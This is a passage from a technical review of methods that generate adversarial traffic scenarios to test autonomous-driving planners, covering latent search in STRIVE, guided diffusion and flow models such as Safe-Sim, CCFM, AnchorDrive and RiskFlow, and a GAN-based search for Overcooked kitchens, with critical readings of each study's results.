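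The next two terms keep the scene realistic:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\gamma^i\log p(\mathbf{z}^i\mid X,\mathcal{M}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}=\frac1N\sum_i\gamma^i\,\|\mathbf{z}^i-\mathbf{z}^i_{\text{init}}\|^2,\qquad \gamma^i=1-\sum_t\delta^i_t.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ penalises latent vectors that are unlikely under the learned prior, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}$ penalises distance from the latent vectors that reproduce the recording. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}$ reuses the overlap penalty from training to discourage the other vehicles from hitting one another or driving off the road.

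### Relaxing the prior for the attacker

The factor $\gamma^i$ is close to one for a bystander and close to zero for the likely attacker. In the constructed example it is 0.007 for A and 0.993 for B. In the implementation, the weight on the prior penalty falls from 1 for a distant vehicle to 0.005, rather than zero, for an almost certain attacker, and the weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}$ falls tenfold. Rempe and colleagues loosened the prior this way to make collisions, which their training data lack, easier to reach.

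As a result, the learned model constrains the bystanders but places almost no constraint on the vehicle that causes the crash. The bicycle model still ensures that this attacker moves like a car, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}$ discourages it from leaving the road, but neither measures whether a driver would behave that way. Realism is therefore weakest for the attacker in the seconds that decide the outcome of the test.

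An ablation in the supplement suggests that relaxing the prior penalty was less necessary than it sounds. Rempe and colleagues compared two versions of the search without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}$, one with the relaxed penalty and one with the full penalty on every vehicle. The relaxed version caused a collision in 34.6% of the scenes and the full version in 30.5%, a difference of about 20 crashes in roughly 500 scenes. On 33 scenes in which every version of the search caused a crash, the full penalty made the attacker's latent vector far more typical under the prior, reducing its average negative log-likelihood from 579 to 89. A heavier penalty would presumably have reduced the number of crashes further.

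These likelihood values need careful interpretation. In 32 dimensions, a random draw from the prior scores on average only 16 worse than the likeliest point, so a value of several hundred is extreme, but recorded traffic scores almost as badly. When Rempe and colleagues removed the prior penalty, the bystanders, which the search mainly held near their recorded motion, averaged 474. Attackers under the complete objective averaged 517. One likely reason is that when STRIVE fits the initial latent vectors to the recording, it weights matching the motion heavily and likelihood very lightly. Other measures hardly differed between the two versions of the objective. Average attacker acceleration, for example, was 1.19 metres per second squared in the relaxed version and 1.13 in the full one.

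Even the relaxed penalty makes some realistic hazards hard to generate. Rempe and colleagues report that the search has difficulty making a parked car pull out, because this is rare in the training data. Their data cleaning may have made it rarer still, since they removed frames in which more than 30% of a vehicle's outline lay in a car park or off the drivable area.

### Testing whether the crash was avoidable

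A second optimisation looks for a way out of each crash. It keeps the other vehicles on their crash trajectories $Y_{\text{adv}}$ and changes the latent vector of the planner's car:

$$\min_{Z}\ \|Y_{\text{adv}}-Y\|^2-\alpha\log p(Z\mid X,\mathcal{M}),\qquad \min_{\mathbf{z}^{\text{plan}}}\ -w_{\text{prior}}\log p(\mathbf{z}^{\text{plan}}\mid X,\mathcal{M})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}.$$

The other vehicles need their own objective because they react to the planner's car inside the decoder and would otherwise drift from their trajectories. The search runs the planner's car for eight seconds instead of six, so it can't avoid one crash by driving into another just after the scene ends. If the search finds no safe path, STRIVE discards the scene.

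This test is too lenient in one respect, because the optimiser has access to the whole future. In one case it avoided a crash by staying out of a roundabout before any threat was apparent. A planner cannot see the future, so it could not be expected to stay out for the same reason.

It also discards some solvable scenes. Rempe and colleagues ran their rule-based planner with many different settings on the scenes where the optimiser had found a way out and on those where it had not. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash in the first group and 11.8% in the second. So in at least one in nine scenes in the second group, the planner could avoid the crash with some setting.

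### Results on nuScenes

Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 clips and attacked 496. To choose these, they sampled 20 futures per clip from the traffic model. They kept a clip if, in at least one future, another vehicle came within 10 metres of the planner's car from a direction in which a crash was feasible. This filter saves computing time, but it lets the learned prior affect the results before the search begins. It probably drops clips that are dangerous only because of a manoeuvre that the model seldom generates.

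The rule-based planner predicts that other vehicles will follow their lanes, then chooses the path that covers the most distance at a low estimated risk of collision. It updates this choice five times a second. It collided in 1.2% of the unmodified clips and in 27.4%, or about 136, under attack. The second optimisation found a way to avoid 86.8% of these crashes, which leaves about 118 usable scenes, or one for every ten of the original clips. When a replay of the recorded car's path, which could not react, replaced the planner, STRIVE caused collisions in 43.7% of clips, and 82.4% of these were solvable.

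To find out what the learned model contributes, Rempe and colleagues built an attack without it, called Bicycle. Bicycle adjusts the accelerations of one preselected vehicle and penalizes hard acceleration, leaving the road and hitting bystanders. The table covers the 139 clips in which both attacks caused a collision with the replayed car.

| | Bicycle | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
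| Attacker leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded trajectory (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Crashes with a way out | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE's attackers drove more gently and more like recorded cars than those in the other attack. They also scored better on likelihood under the prior, although that score comes from the model STRIVE itself uses. The gain can't be credited to the latent coordinates alone, because STRIVE, unlike the other attack, also moves all the vehicles, lets them react to one another, picks its own attacker and penalises unlikely motion. No version of the experiment applied the learned penalty to a search over raw accelerations.

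The comparison also doesn't show that latent search finds failures more often, since it includes only clips in which both attacks succeeded. STRIVE was much faster against planners that react, because it uses a differentiable stand-in for the planner. Bicycle would have had to estimate gradients by running the planner repeatedly with small changes, which was about 40 times slower and took several hours per scene.

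### Counting the latent numbers

Rempe and colleagues call their latent space low-dimensional. It is smaller than the space of trajectories, since each vehicle's latent vector has 32 numbers and its trajectory has 60, five at each of 12 future steps. But a vehicle's starting state and accelerations determine its path. Two accelerations at each of 12 steps make 24 control values, so the latent vector is a third longer than the controls it replaces. For ten vehicles, the search covers 320 latent numbers instead of 240 controls, while Bicycle varies only 24 controls.

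STRIVE's results therefore can't come from a smaller search space. The decoder helps because changing a single latent number can alter a whole six-second manoeuvre, and the other vehicles adjust to it. The number of dimensions also matters less for a gradient search than for a grid or a Gaussian process, because one backward pass gives the slope in every coordinate.

The extra numbers complicate the realism score because many latent vectors can decode to the same motion, and their prior densities can differ greatly. If the search reaches a vector with low density, an ordinary motion may look improbable. This could be another reason why recorded vehicles score so badly.

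### Improving the planner with its own crashes

Rempe and colleagues used the generated scenes to retune the rule-based planner, choosing the best of 432 combinations of settings such as maximum speed and tolerated collision risk. The results below are for clips they did not use for tuning. They excluded generated scenes in which every combination crashed.

| Planner | Collisions in ordinary scenes | Collisions in generated scenes | Impact speed in generated scenes (m/s) |
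|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 |
| Tuned on ordinary and generated scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 |
| Two sets of settings with a learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 |

Adding the generated scenes to the tuning made the planner safer under attack but raised its collision rate in ordinary driving by nearly a third. The remaining crashes also happened at higher speeds. A single set of settings had to serve both kinds of traffic, so Rempe and colleagues gave the planner a second set for dangerous situations and trained a network to choose between them from the last two seconds of traffic. This removed the increase in ordinary collisions and kept most of the safety gain under attack. Some collisions in ordinary scenes are unavoidable because the recorded vehicles don't react to the planner. Even picking the best settings separately for each ordinary scene left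 a collision rate of 3.2%.

The evidence for the gain may be weak. The three collision rates in generated scenes match 24, 18 and 19 crashes out of 35, or multiples of those numbers. If there were 35 scenes, the improvement is five or six fewer crashes. The attacks also targeted earlier settings of the planner, so the table doesn't show how well the improved version would withstand a new search.

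The generated crashes also revealed a flaw that tuning couldn't fix. Rempe and colleagues grouped the crashes by the attacker's direction and heading at impact, and head-on collisions were the most common type. No combination of settings avoided most of the head-on crashes and most of those from behind, because the planner can't change lanes. The team had built the planner and already knew of this limit, so the result shows that the method can expose a known flaw, but not how well it would find an unknown one.

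### Later variational models

Other researchers have put dangerous driving into the training data instead of relaxing the prior during the search. According to *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, an earlier system called CMTS encodes safe and collision trajectories into the same latent space, along with features of the road map. A tester can then control how dangerous a scenario is by moving along a straight line between latent vectors (*Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy*, 2023).

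Gong and colleagues can also adjust how dangerous the scenes are. They can stop their flow partway between ordinary driving and near misses to get milder scenes, or give the model a label for the desired severity. Near misses made up 28% of scenes with the "nominal" label and 50% with the most severe one. But the generator doesn't use the planner under test, so it produces scenes that are dangerous in general, whereas STRIVE searches for scenes that a particular planner handles badly.

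*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* uses separate models for ordinary and dangerous driving. The VAE trained on crash records takes only seven numbers per encounter. During a closed-loop test, an ordinary motion predictor drives the other vehicles until the system detects a risky situation, and then the search for a dangerous state begins.

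In *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving (Student Abstract)*, a two-page abstract from Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Munich, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) prioritise control over the type of scenario. They train a VAE on about 44,600 motorway manoeuvres of six types, in which a nearby vehicle cuts into, leaves or crosses the test car's lane, moving left or right. They reserve one latent coordinate, $z_{\text{type}}$, for the type. For a manoeuvre of type $y$, this coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_y^2$ specific to that type, while the other coordinates keep the standard normal prior.

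An added training term, $\lambda_{\text{align}}(z_{\text{type}}-\mu_y)^2$, pulls each example towards the centre of its type. An engineer can then generate a cut-in from the left by setting one number. The researchers don't give the model the type as a separate input because they expect this to distort how often each type occurs, and estimates of failure probability depend on those frequencies. A separate classifier disagreed with the intended type in at most 2% of cases. Reconstruction was worst for vehicles crossing the lane to the left, with an error about six times that of the best type, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of examples. They didn't use the model to attack a planner.

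Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) examine such a model more closely in their follow-up, *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*. The model uses ten latent numbers to represent manoeuvres of 100 time steps with three values each, so here the dimension does fall, by a factor of 30. When they changed one coordinate at a time, only four of the ten clearly affected quantities such as speed or final lane position. Doubling a change in a coordinate didn't double its effect, and the shape of the response differed between types of manoeuvre. The coordinate that followed speed was $z_5$ in this model and $z_6$ in the abstract's, so engineers probably have to work out the coordinates' meanings again after each training.

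Mammen and colleagues also checked the generated manoeuvres against limits on tyre friction, sideways acceleration and sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes. For five of the six types, the share that met all the limits was within about five percentage points of the share in the recordings. For vehicles crossing to the left, it fell from 84.3% in the recordings to 74.5% in the generated manoeuvres, and the share that met the jerk limit alone fell from 98.3% to 76.6%. They again cite the small number of examples, and also the sensitivity of jerk to small errors. Unlike STRIVE's decoder, theirs outputs lateral position and speed directly, without a vehicle model. A crash found with this traffic model may therefore depend on a motion that no car could make, and this risk is highest for the manoeuvres with the least data.

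## Steering diffusion and flow models towards collisions

A VAE's decoder produces traffic in a single pass, so STRIVE could steer it only by changing the latent vector at its input. Diffusion and flow models build up traffic over many small steps, and a tester can intervene at each step. Intervening gives the tester more control over the resulting crash but makes the crash's probability harder to work out.

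### From noise to traffic

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, use a flow-matching model that generates the next 3.2 seconds of a vehicle's driving. Its output $x$ has 64 numbers, an acceleration and a rate of turn for each of 32 time steps, and a simple vehicle model turns these into a path. The sampler draws a starting vector $z$ of 64 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and moves it along a velocity field $v$, which is a neural network:

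$$\frac{dx_s}{ds}=v(x_s,s,c),\qquad x_0=z,\quad x_1=x.$$

The context $c$ contains the map and the recent motion of the vehicles. The sampler goes from $s=0$ to $s=1$ in 20 equal steps. Training usually mixes a recorded sequence $x$ with random noise $z$, $x_s=(1-s)z+sx$, and trains the network to predict the difference $x-z$. A very noisy mixture could have come from many recordings, so the network's early steps point towards an average of many futures. The direction becomes more specific as the noise shrinks.

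A diffusion model works in a similar way but usually adds fresh randomness as it goes. In the 50-step model of Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorDrive*, the network estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in the current sample $x_t$, which gives an estimate of the finished traffic:

$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0 for pure noise and close to 1 for clean traffic. The sampler draws the next sample from a normal distribution centred on a weighted sum of $\hat x$ and $x_t$, and repeats. Because $\hat x$ is available at every step, a tester can use it to measure how close the unfinished traffic is to a collision.

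### Three places to intervene

A tester can optimise the starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise is the latent vector and the chain of steps is the decoder, $x=g(z)$. The search then minimises

$$m(g(z))+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|^2,$$

where the second term is, up to a constant, the negative log-density of the noise weighted by $\lambda$. STRIVE's search has the same form, but here each update costs more, since the gradient has to pass back through all 20 steps. A closed-loop test also needs new noise whenever the traffic model replans. With a new plan every half second for eight seconds, the search covers $16\times64=1{,}024$ numbers per vehicle. The penalty also pulls $z$ towards the centre of the normal distribution, where random draws almost never fall. None of the driving systems described below searches over the starting noise.

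Guidance leaves $z$ random and changes the steps. Let $J$ be a cost that is low when a collision is close. At each step, AnchorDrive's sampler replaces the estimate of the finished traffic with

$$\tilde x=\hat x-\eta\,\Sigma_t\nabla_{x_t}J(\hat x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength and $\Sigma_t$ is the variance of the noise at that step. The network then continues from the altered sample, so later steps can adjust the rest of the traffic to it. One guided pass produces a scenario, with no need for hundreds of search iterations. DiFS reaches a similar end without a gradient, by giving the network the desired margin as an input.

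The tester can also run the diffusion model on an autoencoder's compressed codes, as AdvScene does. The cost gradient still guides each step, passing back through the decoder to the code. Guidance can't produce a motion outside the decoder's range, however strong it is.

Optimising the starting noise is latent search in the strict sense because it varies only the input to a fixed function $g$, whereas guidance changes $g$ itself. Diffusion in an autoencoder's latent space counts as latent search only if an optimiser varies the code or its starting noise.

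With a flow model, a tester can check how far guidance has moved a scenario from what the model normally generates. Solving the flow equation backwards from the guided scenario gives the starting vector from which the unguided model would have produced it. The squared length of that vector should be about 64, the number of its coordinates, give or take 11. A value of 200 would mean that the model almost never generates such a scenario without guidance.

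### A tilted bell curve

In its exact form, guidance multiplies the model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the cost. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, write the target distribution as

$$p_{\text{guided}}(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)},$$

where the energy $E$ is the cost and $\beta$ sets the strength.

In a constructed example, $x$ measures how hard a lead car brakes, in standard deviations above its average. The model gives $x$ a standard normal distribution, and the policy fails when $x$ exceeds 3. Let $E(x)=-x$ and $\beta=3$, so that the factor is $e^{3x}$. Then

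$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{3x}=e^{4.5}\,e^{-(x-3)^2/2}.$$

The tilted distribution is normal, centred at 3, with the same variance as before. The probability of a failure rises from 0.00135 to 0.5. At a strength of 1 it would be 0.023, and at 5 it would be 0.977.

As in importance sampling, a tester recovers the original probability by weighting each guided run with

$$\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{guided}}(x)}=e^{-3x+4.5}.$$

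A failure at $x=3$ then counts as 0.011 of a run and a failure at $x=4$ as 0.00055. The weighted average over all guided runs is again 0.00135. Estimating it with a relative standard deviation of ten per cent takes about 340 guided runs, compared with about 74,000 random runs.

Guidance cannot produce a scenario that has probability zero under the model, because the multiplication leaves that probability at zero. Guided traffic therefore never includes the car sliding sideways on ice, which a simple vehicle model cannot represent. Guidance also preserves the relative frequency of hazards with the same energy. If a wrong-way driver is a thousand times rarer than a sudden cut-in under the model, and both end equally close to the car under test, a thousand guided crashes will contain about one wrong-way driver. To see more wrong-way drivers, the tester has to think of that hazard in advance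 and write an energy that favours it.

The weights also carry any error in the model's probabilities into the estimate. The Gaussian braking model described earlier made braking beyond 5 standard deviations about 1,500 times too rare. With $\beta=5$, half of the guided runs would include such braking, which would test the policy thoroughly, but the weighted estimate would still be too low by the same factor. Guidance can therefore expose a hazard that the model underestimates but doesn't rule out, though it can't correct the estimate.

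### Guiding a half-finished scene

The exact tilt is hard to achieve because the energy applies to finished traffic, while the sampler works on noisy traffic. At noise level $t$, the correct push is the gradient of

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta E(x)}\mid x_t\big],$$

an average over every finished scenario that could lie behind the current sample. The usual shortcut, which Pal and colleagues call diffusion posterior sampling, evaluates the energy at the single estimate $\hat x$.

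In the braking example, the shortcut is exact. Given $x_t$, the finished value is normal with mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$ and variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$, so the logarithm is $3\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$ plus a term that does not depend on $x_t$. Both methods therefore apply a push of strength $3\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which rises from near zero at pure noise to 3 at the end of denoising.

It fails when the model has to choose between distinct futures. Suppose a car approaches a fork and turns left or right with equal probability, and the car under test is waiting in the middle. At high noise levels, $\hat x$ is the average of the two paths and leads straight into the waiting car. The cost is already at its minimum there, so guidance has no effect. The sampler then settles on a left or a right turn, both of which miss the waiting car.

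Pal and colleagues therefore describe the shortcut as reliable only near the end of denoising. They apply guidance in the low-noise stage and increase the number of steps from 10 to 20, with more of them in that stage. By then the manoeuvre is probably settled, so guidance is likely to make a cut-in sharper more easily than it can make a car that was going straight cut in.

### Guided attackers on the road

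Safe-Sim, by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), applied guided diffusion to closed-loop attacks on several planners, using recorded traffic from nuScenes and the larger driving benchmark nuPlan. It combines guidance with partial diffusion, which adds only some of the noise to a proposed trajectory before removing it, so the result keeps the proposal's rough shape. This lets the tester choose the type of collision and how aggressive the attacker is. Later work uses Safe-Sim as the standard baseline, and the comparison with CCFM below includes its collision rates.

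Pal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on nuPlan and used it both to plan the tested car's motion and to control an attacking vehicle. They run the attacks in closed loop, treat the planner as a black box, and choose one attacker per scene by hand. The other vehicles follow a standard car-following formula, and pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded motion.

For a cut-in, the energy is the attacker's average squared distance from the centre of the planner's lane. For braking, it is the square of how much farther the attacker travels than a planned slow-down allows. Another energy keeps the attacker on the road. For intersections, Pal and colleagues use a time-to-collision energy. They found that minimising it directly makes the attacker aim at the planner's current position, often causing abrupt or unavoidable crashes, so they aim the attacker at where the planner's car will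 be slightly later. Apart from the time-to-collision energy, nothing in the objective measures how badly the planner is doing, so the method creates a chosen kind of danger and doesn't search for a particular planner's weaknesses.

They tested two diffusion planners, the existing Diffusion Planner and their own variant of it, on 25 scenes with a combined cut-in and braking manoeuvre.

| | Diffusion Planner | New variant |
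|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score without an attacker | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| nuPlan score with an attacker | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| Collisions that were the planner's fault, without an attacker | 4% | 4% |
| Collisions that were the planner's fault, with an attacker | 23% | 26% |
| Attacker's deviation from normal driving | 0.38 | 0.36 |

This measure counts only collisions that are the planner's fault, which makes it fairer than a plain collision rate. The rise of about 20 percentage points is roughly five scenes. The difference between the planners under attack is less than one scene, so the evidence that the new variant is weaker comes from its overall score. The researchers fixed their selection criteria in advance, but they can't rule out bias in picking scenes by hand. The realism measure covers the attacker's speed, jerk and acceleration, and Pal and colleagues call the values comparable to Safe-Sim's.

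In the cut-in and braking scenes, both planners relied on braking and neither tried to steer around the attacker. This is useful to know about the planners, but the choice of attacker limits what else the tests could reveal, because the attacker and both planners learned from the same recordings. If a manoeuvre is rare in those recordings, the planners have hardly encountered it, and the attacker will hardly ever perform it unless someone writes an energy function for it.

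### Letting a language model set the target

Writing an energy function for each hazard takes expertise, and two systems use a large language model for this work. LD-Scene (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) turns a user's description of a crash into a loss function that guides a latent diffusion model. Jiang and colleagues argue that complex interactions are difficult to express this way, and their AnchorDrive gives the language model a more direct role.

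In AnchorDrive's first stage, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro controls both the attacker and the car under test in a closed-loop simulation, and another language-model step checks each plan. The other vehicles follow their recorded trajectories. The language model then picks at most ten anchor points for each of the two cars. Each anchor is a position at a given moment, such as the start of a lane change or the point of impact. In the second stage, a diffusion model regenerates the whole scene, with guidance that steers the two cars towards their anchors, keeps all vehicles on the road and prevents unintended collisions.

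AnchorDrive compares its method with re-implementations of LD-Scene and of a method in which a language model directly edits recorded trajectories. All three methods used motorway traffic filmed by drones. The realism distance measures how much the two main cars' speeds and accelerations differ from recorded ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Intended collision | Main cars leave the road | Realism distance | Scene matches the instruction |
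|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model edits trajectories | 83% | 14% | 7.64 | 78% |
| LD-Scene | 69% | 6% | 0.72 | 55% |
| AnchorDrive without regeneration | 91% | 5% | 2.43 | 85% |
| AnchorDrive | 86% | 2% | 1.15 | 81% |

Regeneration with the diffusion model halved the realism distance and removed collisions with other vehicles, which had occurred in 6% of scenes, but it also lowered the rate of intended collisions by five percentage points. LD-Scene, which relies on guidance alone, stayed closest to recorded driving and caused the fewest crashes. Its figures come from a competing team's re-implementation, so they may understate the original's performance.

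The language model controls both the tested car and the attacker, and no planner takes part, so these collisions aren't planner failures. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the tested car keeps its speed while the attacker cuts in and brakes, but a real planner might slow down. The scenes are best seen as starting points for tests in which a planner takes over the car.

### One step, then a push at the end

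Running a 50- or 100-step sampler at every replanning step is slow. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the average velocity $u$ over the whole path from noise $z$ to actions $x$, so one evaluation gives $x=z+u(z)$. Thirty small gradient steps then adjust $u$ to bring selected vehicles closer to others and keep them on the road. On one graphics card, a scene took 49 seconds, compared with 1.7 to 18 minutes for three diffusion systems that used 100 denoising steps.

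Since $z$ stays fixed, changing $u$ is the same as changing the accelerations and turn rates directly, so RiskFlow is a raw-input search that starts from a generated scenario. Its objective doesn't penalise leaving the learned distribution, so only the starting point and the small size of the changes keep the scenario realistic. Optimising the starting noise of a one-step model would also take little compute, since each gradient would need only one pass through the network.

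Li, Lan and colleagues tested on 100 nuScenes scenes in closed loop, replanning every half second, and did not include a separate planner as the policy under test. Their collision rate counts collisions between any two vehicles. The table shows the results with five controlled vehicles, and "adversarial" refers to the term that brings vehicles together.

| Generator | Guidance | Scenes with a collision | Vehicle states off the road | Distance from human accelerations and jerk |
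|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | none | 48% | 4.25% | 10.94 |
| Diffusion | adversarial | 33% | 4.12% | 11.40 |
| One-step flow | none | 49% | 2.03% | 7.54 |
| One-step flow | adversarial | 45% | 2.06% | 7.35 |
| One-step flow | road | 44% | 0.89% | 7.39 |
| One-step flow | both (RiskFlow) | 46% | 0.89% | 7.69 |

The unguided models produce a collision in about half of the scenes. The underlying recordings contain almost no collisions, so most of these crashes must be modelling errors. Adding the adversarial term on its own lowered the collision rate for both generators at every number of controlled vehicles tested, from 2 to 10. Adding it raised the rate only when the road term was already on, by one or two scenes in 100, and this is the increase that Li, Lan and colleagues emphasise.

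The guidance may have little effect because it changes the actions so little. The optimiser changes each value in an action by roughly its learning rate of 0.001 per step, so 30 steps move it by about 0.03 in normalised units, or about 3% of a standard deviation under the usual normalisation. RiskFlow is good evidence that a one-step generator is faster than 100-step diffusion and keeps vehicles on the road more often. But it doesn't show that its guidance finds dangerous traffic, because it counts crashes caused by the model's own mistakes the same as those caused by the guidance.

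### Soft guidance or hard constraints

Guidance only makes a collision more likely. Li, Liang and colleagues argue that it therefore can't guarantee the location, angle or speed of a collision between two vehicles. CCFM instead imposes these conditions as constraints.

Every half second, CCFM scores each nearby vehicle and each of four types of collision (rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on) by distance, relative position and lane layout, then picks the best pair. The chosen type sets three conditions on the moment of impact, which lies half a second to a second ahead. Specified points on the two cars must meet, the angle between the cars must fall within a range, and the closing speed must reach a minimum, such as 2 metres per second for a rear-end collision or 7 for a head-on one. Let $h(x)$ list the amounts by which the attacker's actions violate these conditions, and let $D$ be the matrix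 of its derivatives. After each of the 20 flow steps, the sampler applies the correction

$$x\leftarrow x-0.8\,D^{\top}\big(DD^{\top}+\gamma I\big)^{-1}h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. It then mixes the corrected actions with the starting noise, $x_s=s\,x+(1-s)\,z$, to return to the right noise level before the next step.

The "hard" constraints are enforced only approximately. If $h$ were linear, one such correction would remove about 80% of the violation, and the sampler then clips acceleration and turn rate to the allowed range. Collisions occurred in only 46% of scenes, partly because the planner reacts and partly because the target is often out of reach. In side collisions, the required contact point was infeasible in 73% of the checks. Of the collisions that occurred, 84% were of the intended type.

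CCFM runs in closed loop and treats the planner as a black box, in that it doesn't need the planner's derivatives. But its sampler takes the planned trajectory as an input, so the attacker has information that a human driver could only guess.

Li, Liang and colleagues compared three systems on nuScenes over eight seconds, all against the rule-based planner from the STRIVE study.

| | STRIVE | Safe-Sim | CCFM |
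|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the attacker hits the tested car | 20.8% | 25.8% | 46.4% |
| Share of these hits on the tested car's rear | 18.4% | 10.2% | 50.5% |
| Attacker leaves the road | 11.2% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Attacker's average distance from its recorded path | 15.9 m | 8.1 m | 12.0 m |
| Other vehicles leave the road | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Other vehicles' deviation from recorded motion | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

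CCFM's lead depends heavily on hits from behind. These make up half of its hits, and STRIVE's objective deliberately avoids them. Without rear hits, Safe-Sim's attacker hits the tested car in 23.2% of scenes and CCFM's in 23.0%. The planner may still be at fault in some rear hits, but the table doesn't distinguish those from cases where the attacker simply drives into the car ahead.

The main realism scores, off-road rate and deviation from recorded motion, cover the unconstrained vehicles, not the attacker. On the measures that cover the attacker, CCFM falls between the other two systems. Its attackers stray farther from their recorded paths than Safe-Sim's, but some deviation is unavoidable because the attacker has to collide and the recorded car didn't.

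In a direct test of soft against hard steering, the unguided flow model caused collisions in 8.2% of scenes and had an off-road rate of 2.3%. Guidance in the style of Safe-Sim raised these rates to 10.2% and 6.2%, while hard constraints raised them to 46.4% and 5.4%. Guidance therefore caused far fewer collisions and damaged realism slightly more. However, the test used only one guidance strength, and in the braking example the chance of a failure rises from 2% to 98% as the strength goes from 1 to 5. The original Safe-Sim, with its own diffusion model, reached a collision rate of 25.8% on the same benchmark. A fair comparison would plot collisions against realism over a range of strengths for both methods.

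The two approaches also differ in how plausible their results are. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are an attacker's braking in two successive moments, each standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9 because people brake smoothly. The attack needs $x_1$ to be about 3. Tilting by $e^{3x_1}$ moves the centre of the distribution from $(0,0)$ to $(3,\,2.7)$, so braking in the second moment increases along with the first. The smallest correction that satisfies $x_1=3$ changes only $x_1$, which moves $(0,0)$ to $(3,0)$, or hard braking followed by none. Under the model, this point is about 200 million times less likely than $(3,\,2.7)$.

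CCFM's later flow steps can smooth out such a jolt, because the network takes the corrected sequence as input and adjusts the rest. But the sampler ends with a correction, so no flow step can smooth out a jolt introduced there. The correction also minimises the change in the actions without accounting for how likely the result is.

A hard constraint also discards probabilities. In the one-number braking example, moving every draw below 3 to exactly 3 puts 99.9% of the draws at a single point. Draws that began at 2.9 and −2 become indistinguishable, and no weight can recover the original probability of 0.00135. Exact guidance keeps this information, but the approximate guidance in the systems above keeps it only roughly. Hard constraints therefore suit a tester who wants to study how a planner responds to a side impact at a given speed, but not one who wants to know how often such an impact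 would happen.

CCFM also caused collisions in 51.6% of scenes with a planner that follows a simple car-following formula, and in 36.1% with one that checks its plans for collisions, which suggests that better planning avoids some of the crashes. On nuPlan, however, the rate reached 83.1% after eight seconds and 95.2% after 20, compared with 42.1% and 50.6% for Safe-Sim. STRIVE uses a second optimisation to check which crashes were avoidable, but Li, Liang and colleagues did not check this, so the 95% rate may mean that the planner is poor or that no planner could have avoided the crashes.

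## Robot environments, camera images and video world models

The rules for a robot's workspace, unlike those of realistic traffic, are often simple enough to write down, so a program can correct the decoder's mistakes before the test begins. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* to search for kitchens in which a robot and a person work badly together.

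### Generated kitchens

The test bed was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players fetch onions, cook soup and deliver two orders. A kitchen is a grid of 15 by 10 tiles, and each tile holds one of eight things, such as a pot, a counter or empty floor. There are $8^{150}$ possible layouts, about $3\times10^{135}$, and nearly all of them are useless. The researchers built 77 layouts by hand from levels of the commercial games, mirrored them to get 308 training examples, and trained a GAN that turns 32 random numbers into a kitchen.

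Most of the GAN's kitchens were unworkable, for example because they had no pot or a wall cut off the serving counter. An integer program repairs each kitchen by finding the whole-number choices that satisfy a list of constraints with the lowest total penalty. The constraints require exactly one robot and one person, one or two of each kind of equipment, a closed border, and a clear path from the person to every object. The penalty is 1 for each tile an object moves and 20 for deleting it, so the program usually moves a badly placed pot instead of deleting it. Every latent vector therefore leads to a usable test, so the search doesn't have to reject invalid ones, as searches over drone courses and roads do. Repair may also produce kitchens that the GAN alone never would.

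The search algorithm, CMA-ME, aims for variety as well as for good scores. It sorts kitchens into an archive of cells according to how the team behaved, for example by how many more orders the robot delivered than the person did. Each cell keeps only its best-scoring kitchen, and the search tries to maximise the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the latent vector in cell $i$ and $f$ is its score. Finding the same failure a hundred times therefore adds nothing. The algorithm draws latent vectors from several Gaussians and moves each Gaussian towards vectors that filled new cells or improved old ones. One search of 10,000 kitchens took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors.

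Fontaine and colleagues looked for failures by scoring each kitchen on how much worse the team did when the robot had to infer the person's next task than when it knew that task. This excludes difficulty caused by the layout, such as a long walk to the stove. STRIVE's check that a crash was avoidable serves a similar purpose.

One of the failures comes from a flaw in the hand-written model of the person, and another comes from the robot's inference method. In the first, the simulated person picks up an onion just as the robot fills the pot, then goes to the pot anyway and blocks the robot's way. In the second, which happens in a different kitchen, both players get stuck in a corridor and the simulator makes random moves to free them. The robot infers from the person's random step backwards that the person wants another onion, so it doesn't make way. Real people may seldom take such a step.

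### What the kitchen search gained, and what people did

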